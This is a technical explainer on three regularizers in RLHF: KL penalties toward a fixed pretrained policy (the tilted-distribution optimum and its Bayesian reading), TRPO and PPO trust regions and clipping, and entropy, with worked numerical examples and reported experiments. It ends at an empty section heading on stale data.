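# Three Regularizers in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Fixed-Prior KL Penalties, Trust Regions and Entropy Bonuses

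## A penalty toward a fixed pretrained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that already writes passable text and trains it to earn a higher reward, which is a score from a second model fitted to human judgments. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, it gives the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word), and so of each whole response. Trainers keep a frozen copy of the original language model, the reference policy ρ, and subtract from the reward a charge for departing from it. Write π for the policy in training, r(y) for the reward of a response y, and β for the weight of the charge. The objective is

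J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π||ρ),

where E is the average over responses drawn from π, and KL(π||ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π(y)/ρ(y)), with log the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so KL(ρ||π) generally has a different value.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents this term as a trust-region penalty, which can be confusing. A trust region usually measures distance from the learner's own previous policy, so its centre moves with the learner. Here the reference policy is fixed for the whole run, so the penalty changes which policy is best. That policy can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

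### The tilted distribution

Fix one prompt and treat the probability of each response as a separate unknown. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation in its most elementary form. The task is to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ρ(y))

while the probabilities sum to one. Attach a multiplier λ to that constraint, differentiate with respect to the probability of a single response, and set the result to zero:

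r(y) − β [log(π(y)/ρ(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log ρ(y) + r(y)/β + c, where c is the same number for every response. Now exponentiate, and pick the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

π_β(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This is the tilted distribution: the reference policy, with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward.

A zero derivative only locates a stationary point. To show that there is one maximum and that this is it, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the divergence of an arbitrary policy from π_β. Since log π_β(y) = log ρ(y) + r(y)/β − log Z, that divergence equals KL(π||ρ) − E[r]/β + log Z, and multiplying through by β gives

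J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π||π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π_β and negative otherwise, so π_β is the unique maximizer. The identity also covers the realistic case in which no setting of the network's weights reproduces π_β exactly. Maximizing J over the policies that the network can express then means minimizing KL(π||π_β) over those policies. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved the same theorem in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They remark that Ziegler and colleagues, who applied the penalty to human preferences in 2019, had stated the formula without deriving it.

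All of this still holds when the model generates a response one token at a time. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalties on each token add up, on average, to the penalty on the whole response. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version for any object that a model builds in steps, provided that the rewards along the way add up to the reward of the finished object. An earlier group had tried KL-regularized training on a toy problem with 25 Gaussian clusters, found that the trained model missed some of them, and attributed the failure to the method. Deleu and colleagues traced it to a reward that broke the condition. With the reward corrected, a lightly modified version of the same algorithm recovered the target.

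### Four responses, solved

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. A, B and C are ordinary, and G is a garbled string whose learned reward is wrongly the highest. The reference policy gives A, B, C and G probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and their learned rewards are 1, 2, 0 and 3.

At β = 1, the weights ρ(y) exp(r(y)) are 1.631, 2.217, 0.0999 and 0.0020. Dividing them by their sum, Z = 3.950, gives the optimum, which is about (0.413, 0.561, 0.025, 0.0005). B is now more likely than A, and G's probability has increased about fivefold but is still negligible.

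The objective is 1.200 at ρ. Always answering B scores 2 − ln(1/0.3), or 0.796, which is worse than not training at all. Always answering G scores 3 − ln(10,000), or −6.21. The tilted distribution scores log Z = 1.374, because it raises the average reward from 1.200 to 1.537 and incurs a KL penalty of 0.163.

The odds between any two responses under the optimum are

π_β(y)/π_β(y′) = [ρ(y)/ρ(y′)] × exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

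This ratio doesn't depend on the learning rate or the number of updates, so training for longer brings the policy closer to it without removing the first factor, the reference policy's odds. When two responses earn the same reward, the second factor is 1 and the optimum keeps the reference policy's odds between them, whatever β is. This can be desirable or undesirable. If ρ strongly favours one of several equally rewarded correct solutions, so will the optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes this a central criticism, arguing that with weak regularization and equal rewards for every correct answer, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated, even if the optimizer works perfectly.

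*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), which studies training against automatic correctness checks, reports results consistent with this. The experiments include runs of a small Qwen model with a penalty toward its initial policy at six values of β. They compare the penalty with replay, in which the model trains again on correct solutions it found earlier. On a planning task called PantryPlan, the initial policy was already varied, with a diversity score of 0.91. With the penalty at β = 0.3, the trained model had a diversity score of 0.931 and solved 82.5% of problems in at least one of eight attempts. With replay, the figures were 0.557 and 79.7%. On a second task, MathIR, the model solved 20.7% of problems within eight attempts at the same β, compared with 81.6% with replay.

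Arithmetic may explain part of the MathIR result. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy multiplies the pretrained model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is about 28 at β = 0.3. If the pretrained model is right 1% of the time, the optimal policy is right about 22% of the time, and more training won't raise that rate. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the penalty preserves diversity and helps generalization when the base model is capable, but can hold learning back when the base model is weak.

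The optimum also stays random. Every response with positive probability under ρ also has positive probability under π_β, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. If ρ(y) = 0, then π_β(y) = 0 however large the reward, since any policy that could produce y would have an infinite KL penalty. Zero probabilities are rare in language models because the output layer normally gives every token a positive probability. In practice, though, a good response can be so improbable under ρ that training never samples it and so cannot reinforce it.

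### The same formula as Bayes' rule

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior over responses and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood. The tilted distribution is the normalized product of the two, which makes it the posterior.

They introduce a binary variable O, "optimality", with P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)) when β = 1, and assume that rewards are never positive so that this likelihood is a valid probability. The example meets that assumption if we subtract 3 from every reward. This leaves the optimum unchanged, since the constant cancels in Z, and makes the likelihoods 0.135, 0.368, 0.050 and 1. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior probability gives 0.0812, 0.1104, 0.0050 and 0.0001, and dividing these by their sum, 0.1966, gives the same four probabilities as before. G has a likelihood of 1, but its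 posterior probability is only about one in two thousand because its prior probability was one in ten thousand.

Training then becomes variational inference, a standard method of approximate inference. The log-probability of the evidence is log Σ π(y) [exp(r(y)) ρ(y)/π(y)] for any policy π. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so this quantity is at least E[r(y)] − KL(π||ρ), which is the penalized objective at β = 1. This bound is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and variational inference maximizes it. The gap between the log-probability and the bound is KL(π||π_β), the same term as in Dymetman's identity.

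This reading is useful mainly because it explains why the penalty is there. With reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley stress that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward. They regard that as a defect in the objective, since a language model ought to produce a range of texts. They also point out that one can now choose the target first and then decide how to reach it, for example by reinforcement learning or by sampling from the original model and discarding unacceptable outputs.

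They also make the bolder claim that the reinforcement learning in RLHF is incidental and that the divergence is responsible for the results. They argue that maximizing reward without the divergence leads to degenerate text, while a related technique that matches a target distribution, and is not equivalent to reward maximization, gets comparable results. The argument shows that having a target distribution matters, but it is weaker support for this particular target.

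One objection is that a system that has to act once should take the action that looks best, since randomizing only lowers its reward, and a designer who wants ten different answers can put variety into the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that in translation or summarization, a user may care only about the single best output. They answer that a full distribution still carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that a language model's most probable output is often poor. The strength of the objection depends largely on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a range of acceptable texts, which the algebra does not settle.

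A likelihood does not normally have an adjustable weight like the 1/β in exp(r/β). Because exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, training at β = 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times. If the learned reward is wrong about G, the posterior is a correct update on false evidence, counted repeatedly. The Bayesian account gives little help in choosing β, as its proponents acknowledge. They also do not explain an earlier RLHF study's finding that average reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of KL(π||ρ) during training.

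### Where the protection runs out

The smaller β is, the more the reward counts against the prior. For the four responses the optimum moves like this:

| β | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.413 | 0.561 | 0.025 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.212 | 0.782 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.941 | 0.00001 | 0.047 |
| 0.125 | 0.0003 | 0.501 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.498 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.120 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.880 |
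| 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000006 | 9 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.999994 |

Lowering β looks like an improvement at first, as the probability of B rises to 94%. As β falls further, the garbled string G becomes more likely than B. G has one more unit of reward than B but is 3,000 times rarer under ρ, so by the odds formula the two are equally likely when exp(1/β) = 3,000, or β = 1/ln 3000 ≈ 0.125. Below that value the optimum favours G, and a better optimizer only reaches that optimum sooner.

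*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, all below the crossing in the example. Only the ratio r/β matters and reward models differ in scale, so that comparison needs care. The paper's own illustration avoids the problem by setting the reward scale from raters' choices. If 80% of raters prefer one of two responses and the reference policy gives both equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

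In general, a bad response needs a reward advantage of β times the logarithm of its relative rarity to become as likely as an ordinary one. A response a thousand times rarer needs an advantage of 6.9β, and one a million times rarer needs only twice that. The penalty still works well against long nonsense. If each of a text's 200 tokens is ten times less likely than the ordinary choice, the text's log-probability is about 460 nats (natural-log units) lower, and at β = 0.1 the reward model would have to overrate it by 46 units. An exploit that consists of one odd phrase, or of a style the pretrained model already uses fairly often, lowers the log-probability by only a few nats, so the penalty doesn't stop it.

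The table also shows that giving every response a nonzero probability guarantees little in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy has full support, meaning that it gives every response a nonzero probability, then the optimal policy does too, and concludes as a corollary that the model cannot collapse. At β = 0.05, C has a probability of about 10⁻²³, which is consistent with the theorem but too small for C ever to be sampled in practice.

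As β goes to zero, the limit of the tilted distribution depends on whether responses tie for the highest reward. If a single response within the reference policy's support is best, it receives all the probability, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) notes in a study of image generators. With a pass-or-fail reward, there are usually many best responses, and Dymetman shows that the limit is then the reference policy conditioned on passing, which is much more attractive. In that paper's toy case, five outputs have reference probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three pass. The limit is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), which preserves the original proportions among the correct outputs.

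Yet models trained against pass-or-fail checks do lose diversity. Dymetman's explanation is that the network cannot represent the ideal policy, and that its second-best choices are bad. For the five outputs, one imperfect policy might stay very near the ideal proportions and pass 93% of the time, while another puts 88% of its probability on a single correct output and passes 98% of the time. The second policy gains 0.05 in passing but loses β times its extra divergence of 0.78, so it scores higher when β is below roughly 0.064. Lowering β to try to reach the well-proportioned limit can therefore drive an actual network toward a handful of answers.

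### Two forces in one term

Expanding the logarithm in the divergence splits the penalty exactly:

−KL(π||ρ) = H(π) + E[log ρ(y)].

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, the average of −log π(y), and rewards spreading probability across responses. The second part rewards responses to which the reference policy assigns high probability. For the tilted distribution at β = 1, the entropy is 0.786 and the average log-prior is −0.950. Their sum is −0.163, which matches the KL penalty found earlier. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states this identity as a lemma and titles it an equivalence between the KL penalty and an entropy bonus. The two are equivalent only if ρ is uniform, because otherwise the log-prior also brings in all the information from the pretrained model.

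If we drop the entropy term but keep the log-prior, the objective becomes the average of r(y) + β log ρ(y) over the policy's answers. These values don't depend on the policy, so the average is highest when the policy always gives the answer with the largest value. The prior still affects which answer that is, but the best policy is no longer random. At β = 1 the values are 0.489 for A, 0.796 for B, −2.30 for C and −6.21 for G, so the best policy always answers B. Above β = 1.44 it always answers A, and below β = 0.125 it always answers G.

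Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010) had reached the same result from the other direction in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*. They minimized a divergence from a posterior of this kind over deterministic policies only, and showed that the problem reduces to ordinary control with −log ρ added to the cost. This is because a deterministic policy can't spread probability across actions, so the closest it can get to the posterior is to concentrate on its peak.

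Slocum and colleagues weight the two parts of the KL penalty separately, with α on the entropy and β on the log-prior, which makes the optimum proportional to ρ(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α). Setting α = β restores the usual formula. They blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity in preference-trained models. On their own analysis, though, the cause seems to be the small weight on the penalty's entropy term, since diversity would collapse completely without any penalty.

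They tested the idea by fine-tuning 7-billion-parameter Mistral models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which targets the same penalized optimum directly from pairs of ranked responses. Raising α made answers more varied and reduced quality less than raising the per-token sampling temperature did. On the hardest grade-school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts per problem, the separately weighted version beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. More variety helps when there are many attempts and the model's most likely approach is wrong. On easy and medium problems, standard DPO did best.

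### From control theory to melodies

The penalty is older than language-model training. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov studied systems that evolve randomly without control, following what he calls their passive dynamics. A controller can change the transition probabilities, but it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the passive dynamics. This penalty was attractive for computation because it allows an exponential change of variables to make the central equation of optimal control linear. Todorov (2014) notes in lecture slides that the controller must assign zero probability to any transition that has zero probability under the passive dynamics.

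*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) uses a physical system's uncontrolled dynamics as the prior, which conveniently rules out physically impossible moves. It shows that the optimal behaviour is those dynamics multiplied by exponentiated negative cost, which is the tilted distribution with costs in place of rewards. In one example, a controller has to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring. The first block can go left or right equally well, and the optimal control gives each direction the same probability, whereas a conventional planner would pick one. Neuroscientists have also used this framework. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, the prior is an animal's default policy, and the divergence represents the cost of overriding it.

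*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) took the step that matters for language models by using a pretrained generator as the anchor. Its related-work section already distinguishes this frozen model from the anchors in two other methods. The original Ψ-learning of Rawlik and colleagues uses the policy from the previous iteration, and the G-learning of Fox and colleagues uses a uniform distribution.

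In the main experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. The melodies it generated wandered and repeated themselves. The researchers then wrote a reward based on rules of music theory (staying in key, resolving leaps, repeating motifs and not repeating a single note too many times) and fine-tuned copies of the network on it, using a frozen copy as the prior. The weight corresponding to β was 0.5.

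They compared three algorithms. The simplest was Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each next note. They added the note's log-probability under the frozen model to the reward. This includes the log-prior term of the KL divergence but not the entropy term, and they note that the learned policy is deterministic. The other two algorithms, generalized versions of Ψ-learning and G-learning, include both terms. Ψ-learning absorbs the prior into the learned values, while G-learning keeps it separate and multiplies it back in whenever the model picks a note.

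In the original network's output, 63.3% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. Fine-tuning cut this to 0.0% with Q-learning, 0.02% with Ψ-learning and 0.03% with G-learning. It also raised the share of notes belonging to a motif from 5.9% to between 69% and 76%. Results on other measures were mixed. G-learning put 28.7% of its notes outside the key, compared with 0.1% for the original network, and resolved fewer melodic leaps than the original did. The reward subtracted 100 for each excessive repetition but added only 3 for a unique highest or lowest note, so it is unsurprising that the drop in repetition was the most reliable improvement.

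To see what the prior contributed, Jaques and colleagues trained a further model on the music-theory reward alone. The frozen network's average log-probability for this model's notes fell to −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026 per note, which is close to the 1/38 given by a uniform distribution over the 38 possible actions. They describe the result as essentially a random policy relative to the learned distribution. The policy itself need not have been random, since it could have followed the music-theory rules rigidly and produced notes that were unlikely under the song data. All three algorithms with a prior stayed above this level through three million training steps. G-learning stayed closest to the data and earned slightly less reward.

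Listeners recruited online then gave 192 ratings of paired melodies. All three fine-tuned models beat the original network by a statistically significant margin. Q-learning and Ψ-learning also significantly beat G-learning, but did not differ significantly from each other. This is good evidence that combining the rules with the prior improved the music, but weaker evidence about the penalty itself, because all three fine-tuned models used the prior and listeners did not rate the reward-only melodies. The similar ratings for Q-learning and Ψ-learning also don't show that entropy was unnecessary, because Jaques and colleagues added randomness to the Q-learning model after training by sampling notes in proportion to their exponentiated values.

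A second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules as strings of characters, showed the weakness expected of a logarithmic penalty. A single nitrogen or a long chain of carbons could score well, so Jaques and colleagues had to add explicit penalties for both. Even then, the fine-tuned model tended to generate simple, carbon-heavy molecules. Carbon was very common in the training data, so the frozen model gave it a high probability, and the penalty did little to discourage more of it. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a standard measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

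## Limits on distance from the previous policy: TRPO and PPO

Most RLHF systems also limit how far a single update can move the policy. Researchers developed these limits for simulated robots and video games, where training usually started from a random network with no pretrained knowledge to preserve. The limits are useful because a batch of samples gives reliable estimates only for policies close to the one that produced it.

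### Why a batch supports only a short step

A trainer samples a batch of responses from the current policy, π_old, scores them, and adjusts the network to make the better ones more likely. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so trainers prefer to make several adjustments from each batch. With each adjustment, the batch becomes less representative of the responses the policy would now produce.

In the four-response example, suppose we use a thousand responses from ρ to estimate the average reward of a policy that gives G a probability of one half. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each response's reward by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For G that ratio is 5,000, but the thousand responses have only about a 10% chance of including even one G. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes a G.

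Generating text one token at a time adds another difficulty. If π_old usually solves an equation correctly once it has set it up, setting up the equation looks like a good step. An update that changes how the policy solves equations may make that estimate out of date. The updated policy may also reach half-finished solutions that appear nowhere in the batch.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, made this precise. Let s be a situation (for a language model, the prompt plus the text so far) and a an action (the next token). The advantage A(s,a) is how much better a is than π_old's average choice in s, if π_old makes all the later choices. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy, without any penalty, and d_π(s) for how often π reaches s, with each later step discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. Then, exactly,

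R(π) = R(π_old) + Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A(s,a).

The awkward term is d_π, because the trainer has only seen the situations that π_old reaches. Putting d_old in its place gives the surrogate objective, which a trainer can estimate:

L(π) = R(π_old) + Σ_s d_old(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A(s,a).

L and R have the same value and gradient at π = π_old. A small enough step that raises L therefore also raises R, but the gradient doesn't determine how small the step has to be.

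### TRPO

Schulman and colleagues answered that with a lower bound:

R(π) ≥ L(π) − C max_s KL(π_old(·|s)||π(·|s)), where C = 4γA_max/(1−γ)²

and A_max is the largest absolute advantage. At π_old the right-hand side equals R(π_old). Any policy that raises the right-hand side above that value must have a true return at least as high. A trainer could thus maximize the right-hand side, collect new data, recompute the advantages and repeat, and the return would never fall.

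The trouble is the size of C. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, it is 39,600. An update that moved the policy by 0.01 nats in even one situation would incur a deduction of 396, while L can rise by at most 100, so the bound could never certify such an update. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the steps would be very small. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), their practical algorithm, therefore replaces the penalty with a limit:

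maximize L(π) subject to average KL(π_old||π) ≤ δ.

TRPO averages the divergence over the situations in the batch because it can't check every possible situation. To find the update, it approximates L with a linear function and the divergence with a quadratic one, then solves the resulting problem with the conjugate gradient method, a standard technique for large systems of linear equations.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) later supplied a guarantee for the averaged version. The proof uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation is at most √(KL/2). It shows that one update with limit δ lowers the return by at most √(2δ)γA_max/(1−γ)². (The paper's constant is slightly tighter than A_max.) At δ = 0.01 and the same γ and A_max, this bound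 is 1,400, although the exact identity already rules out any loss greater than 100. The theory therefore justifies limiting divergence, but practitioners choose the value of δ by trial and error.

The same is true for language models. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the bound for responses of up to T tokens with no discounting. The deduction is 2T(T−1) times the largest absolute reward times D², where D is the largest total variation between the old and new next-token distributions in any context. For a 1,000-token response and a reward of 0 or 1, the deduction exceeds the range of the reward when D is above about 0.0007.

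### PPO

TRPO's update is complicated to compute and does not combine well with some common network designs. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses ordinary gradient ascent instead. PPO collects a batch with π_old, makes several passes over it in minibatches, and then makes the resulting policy the new π_old. The paper proposes two ways to limit how far the policy moves from π_old during these passes.

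One is a penalty with an adjustable weight c:

E[u A − c KL(π_old||π)], where u = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s).

After each update, the trainer measures the divergence and compares it with a target. It halves c for the next update if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles c if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target. This c resembles β in the fixed-prior penalty, but it penalizes distance from the previous policy instead of the fixed prior, and it is adjusted for a different purpose, to keep the size of each update roughly constant.

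The other method, which became the standard one and which RLHF inherited, clips the ratio u:

E[min(u A, clip(u, 1−ε, 1+ε) A)].

The clip function replaces any u below 1−ε with 1−ε and any u above 1+ε with 1+ε. With ε = 0.2, the objective for an action with advantage +1 rises with the action's probability until u reaches 1.2, then goes flat, so the action no longer provides any gradient. For an action with advantage −1, the objective goes flat once u falls to 0.8. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If u has dropped to 0.5 for the action with advantage +1, the unclipped term is 0.5 and the clipped term is 0.8. The minimum is 0.5, which still depends on u, so the gradient can push the probability back up.

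Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. With no limit, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The best adaptive penalty scored 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. These runs used no pretrained model and no entropy bonus, so the collapse without a limit is clean evidence that step limits help even without the other two regularizers. The advantage of clipping over the penalties is smaller and rests on a few tasks that need little compute.

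Colletti and Holzinger (2026) showed in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty reproduces the gradient of PPO's clipped objective exactly if the penalty's weight may vary from sample to sample. The weight jumps at the edge of the clipping range. On five robotics benchmarks, the penalty and clipped versions produced indistinguishable training curves.

### Where many small steps lead

Now suppose that updates are exact: there is one prompt, the reward of every response is known, and the policy can take any form. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) writes a common PPO-style objective as expected advantage minus a multiple of KL(π||π_old), and Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, solve it for one prompt. Write π_k for the policy after k updates and 1/η for the weight of the penalty. Each update maximizes

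E[A_k(y)] − (1/η) KL(π||π_k).

This is the fixed-prior objective with π_k in place of ρ and 1/η in place of β, so the solution has the same form: π_(k+1)(y) is proportional to π_k(y) exp(ηA_k(y)). With a single prompt, the advantage is the response's reward minus the current average reward. The average is the same for every response and cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one, leaving

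π_(k+1)(y) ∝ π_k(y) exp(ηr(y)).

Start from ρ. The first update gives ρ exp(ηr), the second multiplies that by exp(ηr) again to give ρ exp(2ηr), and in general

π_k(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(kηr(y)).

That is the tilted distribution with β = 1/(kη), so after k updates the policy is the same one that a fixed-prior penalty of weight β would produce. Each further update lowers the equivalent β. An update adds η(r(y) − r(y′)) to the log-odds between two responses, while the contribution from the starting policy ρ stays the same size, so the relative influence of ρ shrinks toward zero. In the limit, only the highest-reward responses keep any probability. Exact TRPO also provably reaches the unregularized optimum.

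TRPO and the penalty version of PPO use the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π_old||π). Jia and colleagues note that either direction supports the improvement guarantee, because total variation is symmetric and Pinsker's inequality bounds it using either divergence. For small steps, the two directions also give nearly the same update, so the formula approximates what these algorithms would do without sampling error.

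For the four responses at η = 1, the path looks like this:

| Updates | Equivalent β | B | G | Average learned reward | KL from previous policy | KL from ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.561 | 0.0005 | 1.54 | 0.163 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.782 | 0.002 | 1.78 | 0.112 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.948 | 0.017 | 1.98 | 0.031 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.941 | 0.047 | 2.03 | 0.026 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.501 | 0.498 | 2.50 | 0.120 | 4.50 |
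| 9 | 0.111 | 0.270 | 0.730 | 2.73 | 0.111 | 6.46 |

The first update gives the β = 1 answer from the previous section, and later updates give the answers for smaller and smaller β. G rises from about 5% after five updates to 50% after eight and 73% after nine.

The first update moves the policy 0.163 nats, and no later update is larger. The nine divergences sum to 0.75 nats, yet the policy ends up 6.46 nats from ρ, because KL divergences along a path do not add up to the divergence between its ends. Monitoring only the size of each update would therefore not reveal how far the policy has moved from ρ.

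A tighter limit delays the problem. If every update moved exactly 0.01 nats along this path, G would reach 50% after about 22 updates. Cutting the limit to 0.0025 nats would roughly double the number of updates, because for small steps the divergence grows with the square of the step size.

### Is it really only a speed limit?

A step limit probably affects more than speed, for several reasons. The most practical is that real training stops. If training in the example stops after four updates, the policy answers B about 95% of the time and G less than 2% of the time, the same policy that a fixed-prior penalty with β = 0.25 would produce. In this sense, small steps and a fixed number of updates keep a policy near its start, and researchers have measured how well early stopping substitutes for the penalty in actual networks.

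But the protection comes from stopping in time. The learned reward rises at every update, so the trainer can't use it to decide when to stop, and a run that goes on a little too long loses the protection. A penalized run can continue indefinitely because its optimum is fixed. A single stopping time also may not correspond to a single β across prompts. Real networks learn some prompts faster than others, so the policy may have gone well past the best point on one prompt when it has barely moved on another.

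Small steps also put a mathematical limit on total drift. By Pinsker's inequality, an update with a KL limit of δ = 0.01 moves the policy by at most √0.005, or about 0.071, in total variation. Unlike KL divergence, total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so after k updates the policy is at most 0.071k from where it started. After 15 updates this bound is 1.06, and because total variation can never exceed 1, the bound no longer rules out any policy. Jia and colleagues' training runs go past 1,000 steps.

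The steps taken during training can also affect which of several outcomes a network reaches. The idealized updates reach the same policy from any starting policy that gives every response some probability, but a network that learns from samples isn't guaranteed to do so, and clipping discards part of the evidence. Jia and colleagues studied this in training with automatic correctness checks, where the model makes eight attempts at each problem and the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 7/8. If seven are correct, each has an advantage of 1/8. The exact update would increase the probability of the lone success far more, but a clip of fixed width cuts off both increases at the same ratio of new to old probability.

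They made the upper clip wider for rarer successes and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. They measured how many problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, the model solved at least once in 256 attempts. With fixed clips, especially a symmetric one, this figure collapsed after about 1,000 steps, while the adaptive clip sustained it. Late in training, the adaptive version solved an average of 10.9 problems more than 5% of the time, compared with 6.7 to 8.6 for the baselines. They also switched a fixed-clip run to the adaptive rule at step 600, just as heavy clipping began, and it kept its higher success rate over many attempts, which makes the collapse hard to attribute to something earlier in training.

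A step rule can affect where an actual training run ends up because it determines which evidence the network learns from. It does so without reference to what the pretrained model knew, so the same rule might preserve a useful rare solution on one problem and help the policy exploit a flaw in the reward on another.

PPO's clip also fails to enforce the limit its formula suggests. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports that the ratio rose above 4 on almost all the tasks tested, although the clipping range ended at 1.2. When an action's ratio leaves the range, the action stops contributing to the gradient, but nothing pulls the ratio back. Gradients from other samples can move it further out because all samples share the same network weights. Wang and colleagues checked a million samples and found gradients in this outward direction in 25% to 45% of cases,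 depending on the task.

The KL divergence can exceed its limit even if the ratio stays within the clipping range. Suppose the trainer samples B from π_old, and the update leaves B's probability unchanged while moving all of A's probability to C. B's ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect, but KL(π_old||π) is infinite because the new policy no longer produces A. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are at least three actions. When the measured KL divergence is too large, their method adds a gradient that pushes the policy back toward the trust region, which improved performance and sample efficiency in their tests.

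A strictly enforced clip would still let the policy move far over a whole run. If G's probability grew by a factor of 1.2 at every update, it would rise from one in ten thousand to one half in 47 updates.

### Two jobs for the previous policy

In the original algorithms, π_old is both the behavior policy, which generated the data, and the proximal policy, which the new policy is kept close to. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) separated these roles in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*. The behavior policy must appear in the denominator of the importance-sampling ratio, or the estimate will be biased. They argued that the proximal policy can be any recent policy, whether or not it generated the data.

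For the clipped objective, the separation looks like this:

E[(π_prox/π_behav) min(u A, clip(u, 1−ε, 1+ε) A)], where u = π/π_prox.

If the two policies are the same, the first factor is 1 and the objective reduces to ordinary PPO. If ε is infinite, π_prox cancels and leaves the plain importance-sampled objective, so the proximal policy's only role is to control the update.

To test the idea, they trained PPO on deliberately old data from 16 Procgen games, which are video games with randomly generated levels. They stored each batch and used it a set number of iterations later, with 65,536 game steps per iteration. They compared three objectives. Using a recent policy for both the importance weights and the anchor made training very unstable even when the data was only slightly old, because the weights were wrong. Using the behavior policy for both gave correct weights but tied the learner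 to an old anchor, which held back learning. Using the behavior policy for the weights and a recent policy as the anchor kept performance from falling much until the data was about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 game steps.

Hilton and colleagues concluded that the usual trust-region justification of PPO is "subtly flawed". In their view, PPO needs to limit how fast the policy changes, whatever its distance from the policy that collected the data. But their results also showed that anchoring to that policy gave useful extra stability when the data was very stale, so the distance did matter once it became large enough.

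They also made the proximal policy a running average of recent network weights, which keeps its age steady when the batch size changes. With a related algorithm, they cut the number of parallel copies of each game from 256 to one and adjusted the other settings by formula. The final score differed by only 0.052 on a normalized scale. If PPO worked mainly by staying close to the policy that collected its data, such a large change in how often it collected data should have changed the score more.

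### Stale data in language-model training

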